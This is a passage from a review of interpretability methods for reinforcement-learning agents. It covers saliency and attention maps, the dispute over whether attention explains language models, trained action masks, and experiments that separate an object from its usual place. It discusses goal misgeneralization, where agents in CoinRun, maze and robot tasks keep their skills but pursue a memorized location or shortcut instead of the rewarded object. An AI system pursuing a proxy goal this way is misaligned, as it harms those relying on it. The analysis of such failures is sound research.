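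Researchers have often said that agents playing Breakout learn to dig a tunnel through the bricks and aim the ball at it, and saliency is high on the tunnel. If the agent aims at tunnels, saliency should stay high on the tunnel when it moves. Atrey and colleagues tested this by shifting the whole brick pattern sideways. Saliency on the tunnel weakened when they shifted the bricks left and strengthened when they shifted them right. Moving the ball and paddle left as well did not restore the original saliency pattern. Saliency that seemed to mark an object therefore depended heavily on the object's location. Mott and colleagues' location score is meant to expose this ambiguity.

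The second case comes from Amidar, a maze game in which the displayed score is often as salient as the player's character. Atrey and colleagues guessed that the agent used the score as a guide to its route, and changed the display in four ways over the first 1,000 steps of 50 games. The agent earned less reward, by differing amounts, but the saliency on the score stayed much the same. These are the correlations between the change in reward and the change in saliency:

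| Change to the displayed score | Object maps | Perturbation maps | Jacobian maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back to zero every 5 to 20 steps | 0.274 | −0.10 | not given |
| A random number every 5 to 20 steps | 0.142 | −0.02 | 0.281 |
| Fixed for the whole game | 0.041 | −0.02 | 0.286 |
| Counting down from 3,000 | 0.119 | −0.09 | 0.261 |

The main text describes all but one of the object-map correlations as statistically insignificant, but in the appendix all are significant except the one for the fixed score. The correlations are still weak, as even the highest, 0.274, accounts for under 8% of the variation.

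Atrey and colleagues correctly conclude that saliency doesn't determine behavior, but this is a weaker criticism than it sounds. The maps showed that the score mattered to the agent, and changing the score did harm its play. Saliency measures how sensitive the output is to a region, and an agent can be equally sensitive to two different scores but make a different move for each.

The third case concerns the enemies in Amidar, which seemed more salient when they were near the player. Atrey and colleagues recorded each enemy's distance and saliency over 1,000 frames of ordinary play, then moved enemies nearer or farther away. A negative correlation means that closer enemies were more salient:

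| Enemy | Object maps, ordinary play | Object maps, enemy moved | Perturbation maps, ordinary play | Perturbation maps, enemy moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.036 | −0.001 | −0.204 | −0.126 |
| 2 | −0.298 | 0.039 | −0.191 | 0.132 |
| 3 | 0.119 | −0.022 | −0.283 | −0.008 |
| 4 | −0.275 | −0.028 | −0.320 | 0.003 |
| 5 | 0.047 | −0.063 | −0.217 | 0.032 |

(The −0.298 is probably a misprint for −0.030, because its p-value of 0.35 would be impossible for so strong a correlation over 1,000 frames.)

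Atrey and colleagues report no correlation between an enemy's distance and its salience for any type of map, even in ordinary play. But in their results for the perturbation maps, all five enemies were significantly more salient when close. When the experimenters moved the enemies, only the first still showed a significant effect, and it was weaker, though the samples for the other four were smaller too. This supports their general warning better than their summary does, because a pattern that was clear in ordinary play mostly disappeared under intervention, so distance may not have caused it.

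Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to generate hypotheses and then testing them by experiment. That advice also applies to attention maps, but the case studies don't show that attention maps fail, because none of the agents had attention. They also expect repeated interventions to work badly on agents with memory. Mott and colleagues' agent has memory in both its vision layers and its LSTM, so an experimenter would have to restore both before each new change.

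### The dispute over attention in language models

Language researchers had the same argument about attention in the same year. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied classifiers that read a text, give each word an attention weight, and make a prediction from the weighted sum. They reasoned that if the weights explain the prediction, words with high weights should also matter by other measures, and different weights should lead to different predictions.

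Most of their classifiers used a bidirectional LSTM, which reads the text forwards and backwards, so the vector at each word also carries information about the others. They ranked words by attention and by gradient and compared the rankings, with 1 for identical order and 0 for no relation. Agreement averaged about 0.37 on movie reviews and about 0.1 on newsgroup posts. When they replaced the LSTM with a simpler encoder, in which each vector depends on one word alone, average agreement rose to about 0.65 on both.

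They also changed the attention weights while leaving the rest of the classifier alone. The classifier gave one negative review a score of 0.01, with most attention on the word "waste". They searched for and found a very different set of weights, with most attention on "was", that gave the same score. Randomly shuffling the original weights typically changed the score by only 0.006.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the comparison of rankings but objected to the altered weights. The classifier learned its weights together with its other layers, so replacing them by hand, separately for each text, doesn't show that any trained model would attend that way. They also argued that if several explanations fit a prediction, each can still be *an* explanation. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) restates the first point as a claim that models with such alternative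 weights exist but are hard to reach by ordinary optimization.

Wiegreffe and Pinter also tested whether the classifiers needed attention at all by training versions with uniform weights and comparing F1 scores, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1. On news articles, the score was 0.960 with uniform weights and 0.964 with learned ones, so scrambling the weights there can't reveal much. On hospital records of patients with and without diabetes, the score was 0.706 with uniform weights and 0.775 with learned ones.

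In another test, they gave fixed attention weights to a simple network that processes each word separately. On the diabetes records, this network scored 0.753 with the LSTM's weights, 0.699 when it learned its own, 0.503 with weights from a model they had trained to attend differently from the LSTM, and 0.404 with uniform weights. The LSTM's weights therefore carried information about which words mattered. But on the anemia records, the weights from the model trained to attend differently did just as well as the LSTM's, scoring 0.932 against 0.931.

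This dispute also applies to Mott and colleagues' agent, despite its bottleneck. Jain and Wallace's classifiers have a bottleneck too, since their last layer receives only the weighted sum, yet their attention agreed poorly with other measures of importance. A likely reason is that the encoder mixed information between positions, since agreement was much better with an encoder that didn't. The agent probably falls between these two encoders, because its convolutions mix only neighboring cells but its vision memory spreads information further at every step.

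The argument that different attention weights can produce the same output seems weaker against the agent. A classifier reduces a whole review to one number, and many different words can lead to that number. The agent's answer includes 64 location channels, so moving a head's attention from one ghost to an identical ghost elsewhere changes the answer. Whether the change affects the action depends on the later layers. Mott and colleagues did not test for this effect by shuffling the weights.

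Wiegreffe and Pinter's test of whether a model needs its learned attention, which is to train it with uniform attention instead, applies fully to these agents. Mott and colleagues did not run it. Their closest test removed the top-down queries, and this made no difference to the score in Enduro. Their published what-where maps therefore come from a game in which the agent could have scored as well without choosing its queries from memory.

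Wiegreffe and Pinter also retrained their classifier from eight random starting points and found that, on some texts, this alone changed the weights a lot. Mott and colleagues don't report whether a second agent, trained on the same game, would develop the same trip-wires. There is some encouraging evidence from ordinary agents. In *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained five agents on each of six Atari games and found an average correlation of 0.924 between their blur-based saliency maps. That result may not extend to attention heads, which can swap roles without affecting the agent's play.

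Later work began to combine attention with other measures and to use interventions. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) describes an experiment by Serrano and Smith, who removed words one by one until the prediction flipped. Ranking words by attention combined with its gradient predicted their importance better than ranking them by attention alone. Including the gradient would also suit the agent, because the gradient is near zero for an attention head that the later layers ignore. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) still describes whether attention explains a model's behavior as contested. It shifts 16–24% of a language model's attention and checks whether the model's behavior changes in the predicted direction.

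### Masks trained to preserve the action

Another approach searches directly for the part of the frame that is enough to produce the agent's action. Zuo, Khan and colleagues (2024) trained a separate network to do this in *Why the Agent Made that Decision*, an IJCAI 2025 paper. Their method, VisionMask, leaves the agent unchanged and works on agents without attention mechanisms.

The network takes a frame $s$ and produces one mask $m_i$ for each possible action $i$, with a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel. The mask blends the frame with a plain background $r$:

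$$s_i = s \odot m_i + r \odot (1 - m_i)$$

The agent then processes the masked frame. Let $z_{ij}$ be its logit for action $j$ when it sees the frame through the mask for action $i$, and let $a$ be the action it chose on the original frame. Apart from a constant factor, the main part of the training loss is

$$-\log\frac{\exp(z_{aa})}{\sum_i \exp(z_{ai})} \;-\; \log\frac{\exp(z_{aa})}{\sum_i \exp(z_{ia})}$$

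The first term is small if the agent prefers $a$ to the other actions when it sees only what the mask for $a$ lets through. The second is small if the masks for other actions make $a$ less likely than its own mask does. A third term pushes the agent towards having no preference among actions when it sees only the part outside a mask, and a fourth keeps each mask small.

The loss preserves the agent's choice but not its probabilities. If an agent gives "left" a probability of 0.40 and "right" 0.38, a mask that raises "left" to 0.95 has a low loss, even though it turns a near tie into a confident decision.

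Zuo and colleagues report how often the agent chose the same action on the masked frame, as well as two measures called deletion and insertion. Deletion removes pixels from the most important to the least and averages the probability of the original action along the way, so lower is better. Insertion adds pixels in the same order, and higher is better. The table compares VisionMask with the blur method of Greydanus and colleagues, with all figures in percent:

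| Environment | Same action: VisionMask / blur | Deletion: VisionMask / blur | Insertion: VisionMask / blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Mario Bros. | 95.9 / 16.9 | 20.4 / 56.4 | 67.6 / 20.2 |
| Enduro | 98.7 / 27.4 | 32.9 / 34.6 | 41.2 / 33.3 |
| Seaquest | 99.6 / 44.6 | 6.4 / 14.4 | 34.3 / 7.9 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 98.7 / 46.1 | 17.0 / 39.1 | 62.8 / 14.2 |
| VizDoom | 87.8 / 75.2 | 14.2 / 20.7 | 18.1 / 17.2 |
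| Highway driving | 98.1 / 92.7 | 19.8 / 20.9 | 25.8 / 24.7 |

VisionMask also did better than the four other methods in the comparison on all of these measures except deletion in Super Mario Bros., where a method called RISE reached 18.9.

The first column overstates VisionMask's advantage, because VisionMask trains on almost exactly that quantity, while the blur method's scores were not designed to serve as a mask. Keeping the same action is also weak evidence on its own, since the agent did so in 80.5% to 92.6% of frames with RISE's maps, which were nearly uniform and gave a viewer almost no information. Deletion and insertion are fairer tests, and on these VisionMask's lead is large in Super Mario Bros. and Ms. Pac-Man but small in Enduro and the highway task.

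The mask network could also learn to find patterns that trigger an action without containing what the agent normally relies on, because it trains on the agent's own responses and nothing in the loss prevents this. The masked frames are also images that the game would never draw, and Atrey and colleagues object to blurring for the same reason.

Zuo and colleagues tested some masks by removing single objects. In one Enduro frame, the agent moved left to avoid a blue car. With the car removed, it moved left and accelerated. In Seaquest, removing a shark made the agent stop firing. These examples support the idea that the masks highlight objects that affect the agent's actions, although Zuo and colleagues chose which examples to show. The examples can't separate what the agent looks at from where it looks, because removing the car also empties its location.

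### What people learn from the maps

Zuo and colleagues showed 63 people nine frames with the agent's action and the VisionMask map, and asked them to answer yes or no to whether the map's explanation seemed reasonable and matched their own understanding. More than 89% found the maps helpful. The study measured whether people approved of the maps, but a map that highlights the nearest enemy will match most viewers' guesses even if the agent was responding to something else.

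A stricter test is to have people predict the agent's next move. In the Ms. Pac-Man study by Iyer and colleagues, people did this about equally well with object saliency maps and with plain screenshots. Zuo and colleagues included no prediction task, and Mott and colleagues ran no user study.

A map that looks sensible to people may not show what drives the agent's actions. In research on language, *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention* (2019) reports that crowd workers judged one model's attention weights sensible 93.3% of the time. But trying words in order of attention took about 17 attempts on average to reach the word that most influenced the prediction, which was worse than picking words at random.

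Comparing maps with human eye movements has a similar limitation. Guo and colleagues compared their agents' saliency maps with a model of where expert players look. The average correlation rose with the agents' game scores, from 0.170 before training to 0.320 afterwards. So agents that play better look at more of the same things as people, but this doesn't show that the maps are faithful, since an agent can play well without playing as people do. Guo and colleagues found a difference from human play in Breakout when they varied how much the agents valued distant rewards. An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 attended mainly to the ball, while one with 0.9999 attended to the number of lives left, which human players rarely look at.

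## Tests that separate an object from its usual place

If an object appears in the same place throughout training, an agent earns the same reward whether it pursues the object or goes to the place. Neither its score nor a heatmap of ordinary play can show which it learned, so an experimenter has to move the object to find out.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, separated objects from their usual places in several games. They use the term goal misgeneralization for cases where an agent keeps its skills in changed conditions but pursues something other than what training rewarded. An agent whose capabilities fail instead dies, gets stuck or wanders. They consider goal misgeneralization more dangerous because a skilled agent with the wrong goal can do far more harm than an incompetent one.

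### A coin at the end of every level

One of the games was CoinRun, the platform game that Hilton and colleagues used. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, beside a wall. The rest of the layout varied across 100,000 generated levels, so the agents could not memorize a sequence of moves. In the test levels, the coin was in a random reachable place. The agents still dodged enemies and obstacles well, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

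An agent that ignores coins will still collect some, because they lie in its path. Langosco and colleagues therefore worked out how often an agent would run into an invisible coin. Their agents missed the real coin less often than this baseline predicts, so the coin may have had a little influence. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a similar experiment in which the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%, and suggests that the trained agent may only have been better at avoiding monsters and lava. Without the baseline, 59% would look like the score of an agent that usually goes for the coin.

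When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, agents missed it much less often in the test. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which replicates the experiment, an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level could handle coins placed anywhere.

### Cheese in the corner of a maze

In the second game, a mouse has to find cheese in a maze. Langosco and colleagues trained agents with the cheese always in the top right corner and then placed it at random. The agents ignored the cheese and went to the corner. Placing the cheese within a larger region during training helped, but the agents still relied on location until the region was quite large. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) rebuilds the task with the cheese in the top left corner. One of its methods for editing levels randomizes the cheese's position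 with a set probability and otherwise puts it in the corner, so an experimenter can control how often the cheese is in its usual place.

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied one of these networks more closely in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. Its training mazes had the cheese somewhere in the top right 5 × 5 squares. In 5,239 mazes where the routes to the cheese and to the top right corner split, the agent reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. So this agent pursued both the object and its usual place. Networks trained with the cheese in only the top right square, or the top right 2 × 2 squares, did not pursue the cheese outside the corner region.

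Three distances predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether the agent would reach the cheese: the number of steps from the fork to the cheese, the straight-line distance between them, and the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner. Mini and colleagues emphasize the straight-line distance from the fork, since an ideal agent would care only about the number of steps. They infer that seeing cheese nearby triggers pursuit. But leaving out the straight-line distance from the fork lowers the accuracy only to 81.7%, while leaving out the distance from the cheese to the corner lowers it to 75.9%. The cheese's usual place in the corner therefore seems to have influenced the agent even when it went for the cheese.

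Moving an object doesn't show which part of its appearance the agent responds to. In another maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line, which they placed at random. When they then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, it chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so it had learned to follow the color more than the shape. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ranks colors and shapes by how strongly they influence which objects maze agents pursue. After an agent had trained on one goal object and then a different one, features unique to the first object still attracted it.

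An agent can also make mistakes by following an object's appearance. In a game that rewards opening chests with keys, the top right corner of the screen shows the keys the agent already holds. Langosco and colleagues report that the agent sometimes spent the rest of an episode trying to collect these displayed keys.

### A cheese signal inside the network

Mini and colleagues also looked for where the network represents the cheese. One layer, about halfway through the network, has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid. They identified 11 channels by eye whose activity tracks the cheese's position in the maze.

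Replacing these channels' activity with activity recorded in another maze tests whether the network uses the channels. When the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, the most likely action at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes. When it was in the same place, the action changed in 11%. The channels therefore affect the action mostly, but not only, through the cheese's position.

Mini and colleagues could also redirect the agent by raising a single number in one channel, at a position without cheese. They measured how well this worked by the probability of each move along the direct path to the target, averaged as

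$$P = \Big(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1} \pi(a_i \mid s_i)\Big)^{1/t}$$

where the path has $t$ moves, and $\pi(a_i \mid s_i)$ is the probability of the correct move $a_i$ from square $s_i$. In 13 × 13 mazes, $P$ averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. These numbers sound high, but on a ten-move path, a value of 0.695 means only about a 2.6% chance of making every move correctly the first time. Putting real cheese at the target worked better than either edit, which suggests that the network also detects cheese in other ways.

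The edits worked worst for targets far from the route to the top right corner. When Mini and colleagues copied in activity from mazes with cheese at the bottom right, the agent still headed for the top right in most of their examples. A network can therefore contain a signal for the object's location, and even use it in some mazes, while the agent goes to the usual place in others.

### The two-by-two test

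A complete test varies two things: whether the object is present, and whether the place is the usual one or a new one. Three kinds of frame cover all four combinations, because a frame without the object shows both places empty. The following table shows what three kinds of agent would do:

| | Content-driven agent | Location-driven agent | Mixed agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object in the usual place | Goes to the object | Goes to the same spot | Goes to the same spot |
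| Object in a new place | Goes to the object | Goes to the usual place | Goes to either, perhaps depending on distance |
| Usual place, no object | Has no reason to go there | Goes there | Often goes there |
| New place, no object | Gets there only by chance | Gets there only by chance | Gets there only by chance |

The first row is ordinary training, where all three agents behave alike. The last row is a control, which serves the same purpose as the invisible coin.

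In an agent like that of Mott and colleagues, the same frames would also test what draws an attention head. Suppose the object's appearance can add 3 to the content score and the usual place can add 2 to the location score. Relative to the empty new place, the scores would be as follows, with the content score first and the location score second:

| | Content-driven head | Location-driven head | Mixed head |
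|---|---|---|---|
| Object in the usual place | 3 + 0 | 0 + 2 | 3 + 2 |
| Object in a new place | 3 + 0 | 0 + 0 | 3 + 0 |
| Usual place, no object | 0 + 0 | 0 + 2 | 0 + 2 |
| New place, no object | 0 + 0 | 0 + 0 | 0 + 0 |

When the object moves, it scores 3 and its empty usual place scores 2, so the mixed head gives the object about 2.7 times as much attention as the empty place. A plain attention map would show two bright spots, and the separate scores would be needed to explain them.

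The experimenter should restore the agent's memory to the same state before showing each frame. The queries are then identical, so the location scores can't change, and any arbitrary constant in the scores cancels out of the comparison. The test can also detect position information that has leaked into the content channels. If $U$ is the usual place and $N$ the new one, the object's effect on the content score in each place is

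$$\Delta_U = \text{what}(U, \text{object}) - \text{what}(U, \text{empty}), \qquad \Delta_N = \text{what}(N, \text{object}) - \text{what}(N, \text{empty})$$

The two effects should be equal if only the object's appearance matters. If they differ, either information about position has leaked into the content channels or the object's surroundings affect its features.

Mott and colleagues did not run this test. They pasted a fish into Seaquest, which covers only one of the four combinations, a familiar object in an unfamiliar place. Langosco and colleagues came closer, but they measured the value estimate instead of attention scores. They compared 950 CoinRun images from different stages of the levels, with and without a visible coin. The value estimate fit the location-driven pattern, since it was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere and the coin made no significant difference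 at any stage.

When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there. So the policy had learned to move right, even though the value estimate favored the wall and was highest just before it. Derivative-based maps of the value estimate highlighted the wall and occasionally the coin. The maps alone did not establish whether the coin mattered, but the comparison of images tested this directly.

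In this experiment, "place" can mean a location in the game or a position on the screen. The CoinRun view scrolls with the player, so the end of the level has no fixed position on the screen. An attention head could find the end wall by its appearance, and a what-where map would then be red even though the agent was heading for a place in the game. In the maze, the agent sees the whole layout at once, so a location score could lead it directly to the corner.

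A location-driven agent also has to be distinguished from one that simply fails. Langosco and colleagues propose comparing two explanations of an agent's path $\tau$:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p_{\text{dev}}(\tau \mid d)\,\eta_{\text{dev}}(d)$$

The first averages over possible goals $R$, and the second over "devices" $d$, which are policies without a goal. The weights $\eta$ are the prior plausibility of each goal or device. In a test on artificial paths in a 20 × 20 grid, paths that led to the goal's old position had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, while paths that mostly wandered had a probability of 0.0674. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

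### Attending to an object and pursuing it

An agent may attend to a coin because of its appearance without pursuing it. It could find the coin this way and still run to the wall. Hilton and colleagues found a feature that responds to coins in their CoinRun agent, but this doesn't show that the agent would follow a coin to a new place. Conversely, an attention head could attend to one patch of the screen by location alone, and the agent could still go after any coin that appeared there.

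Experiments on robots provide the most direct evidence that an agent can attend to one object and pursue another. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) is a benchmark that changes familiar simulated tasks, for example by swapping the positions of the requested object and another one. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used it to test six vision-language-action policies and recorded where the gripper first closed. Five went almost exclusively to the requested object's old place, which now held a different object. The sixth, $\pi_{0.5}$, reached the moved object in 42 of 200 runs.

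In the next test, the scene stayed the same but the instruction requested a different object in it. Three policies still went to the place that the scene's original task required. The other three, including $\pi_{0.5}$ in most runs, went to where the newly requested object had been in training, so they seem to associate the object's name with that location.

Yet attention in $\pi_{0.5}$ did follow the object. When Zhang and colleagues moved a wine bottle, the share of attention from the words "wine bottle" to the bottle's new position rose from 0% to 30%. Across nine objects, attention to the moved object was 6.4 times the image average. Someone who saw only the attention maps would expect the robot to reach for the object.

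To find out why the robot usually failed to reach an object that had been moved, Zhang and colleagues blocked each of the two routes by which the instruction affects the action. In one route, information from the instruction passes through the image patches to the part of the network that generates the action. In the other, that part receives the instruction directly. For this test they excluded runs in which the moved object was in another task's training place, which left 29 successes in 200. Blocking the route through the image reduced these to 0. Blocking the direct route raised them to 64, although the attention from the action to the moved object hardly changed. So the robot needed the image route to reach the moved object, but the direct route often overrode it. When every object was in its usual place, the robot still reached the object in 199 of 200 runs with the direct route blocked.

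Zhang and colleagues turned this result into a correction that needs no retraining. The policy generates a movement by gradually adjusting random numbers, and $v$ is the adjustment at one step. If $v_g$ is the part of $v$ that disappears when the image can't take in the object names, and $v_d$ is the part that disappears without the direct route, the corrected adjustment is

$$\tilde{v} = v + a\,v_g - v_d$$

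where $a$ sets how much to strengthen the route through the image. On the benchmark's test with moved objects, this raised the rate of reaching the target from 22.0% to 52.6%, and the rate of completing the task from 16.6% to 40.8%.

Attention in the same policy doesn't always follow the requested object. In an example from *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026), the instruction changed from tomato sauce to BBQ sauce while the scene stayed the same. The new target could be decoded from the network's activity, but attention stayed on the tomato sauce and the robot grasped it. The paper does not claim that the attention caused the mistake.

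These policies learned from demonstrations and follow written instructions, so the figures don't show how often attention and pursuit diverge in game-playing agents. Varying places in training does seem to help robot policies too. *RageVLA* (2026) trains a robot policy on scenes that put every object and fixture in a random position and orientation. The policy's performance falls far more slowly than $\pi_{0.5}$'s as objects move farther from their usual places.

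### Keeping the positions and removing the appearance

A different kind of experiment leaves objects in place but hides what they look like. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*, Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025) trained Atari agents on several simplified versions of the frame. Object masks black out the background but keep each object's appearance. Binary masks replace every object with a plain white box. Class masks give each type of object its own shade, and planes put each type in a separate black-and-white image. The semantic vector replaces the image with a list of the objects' properties, such as position and size.

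They tested the agents on changed versions of Pong. In the ordinary game, the opponent's paddle follows the ball up and down, so an agent can infer the ball's height from the opponent. The "lazy" opponent stops moving when the ball heads towards the agent, and the hidden opponent is invisible. Scores run from −21 to 21:

| Input | Ordinary Pong | Lazy opponent | Hidden opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
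| Ordinary grayscale frames | 21.00 | −4.38 | not given |
| Object masks | 21.00 | 20.00 | 21.00 |
| Binary masks | 21.00 | 11.25 | 21.00 |
| Class masks | 21.00 | 8.25 | 21.00 |
| Planes | 21.00 | 12.44 | 21.00 |
| Semantic vector | 21.00 | −21.00 | −20.88 |

The perfect scores with binary masks show that an agent can play Pong from the positions and sizes of plain boxes. Object masks, which keep appearance, did best against the lazy opponent, so the agents' protection from it did not come from hiding appearance. The agent that used the semantic vector lost every point, even though the vector also contains the positions. Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues attribute the protection to the masks combined with the convolutional network's bias toward nearby information, which favors the ball because the ball bounces off the agent's own paddle.

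Removing part of the image can also make an agent depend more on memorized places. In River Raid, where the player flies along a river, the masks remove the river. The agents with masks and the one with ordinary frames all scored roughly 8,000 points. When the experimenters changed the river's layout, the agent with ordinary frames fell to 6,689 points, while those with masks fell to between 2,705 and 2,932. The agents with masks had probably learned the river's course during training, since they could not see the banks.

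Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, tested many more altered games. They point out that a Pong agent relies on the opponent's paddle, even though its importance maps highlight the ball and both paddles and so suggest that it tracks everything relevant. Most of their changes make a game easier, for example by stopping all the cars in Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a road. One of the smallest changes moves the shields in Space Invaders by one or three pixels.

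More than 120 people practiced one of 15 games and then played both the original and a changed version. Their scores rose clearly in 13 games and fell in Bank Heist and Ms. Pac-Man. The agents' scores fell sharply in most of the changed games. Even agents trained with IMPALA, the system Mott and colleagues used, lost more than half their score in 10 of the 15. Agents that receive object descriptions instead of pixels handled changed colors well, but most changes to how the game works still lowered their scores considerably.

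Blüml, Tatai and colleagues conclude that the agents had learned shortcuts, because an agent that had learned the intended skills should not find a simpler game harder. The Pong results support this for one shortcut. In other games, a lower score could also mean that the network fails to recognize what is in an unfamiliar frame, even if the frame looks simpler to a person. Recording where the agent goes, as in the coin and cheese experiments, would help distinguish this failure from a wrong goal.
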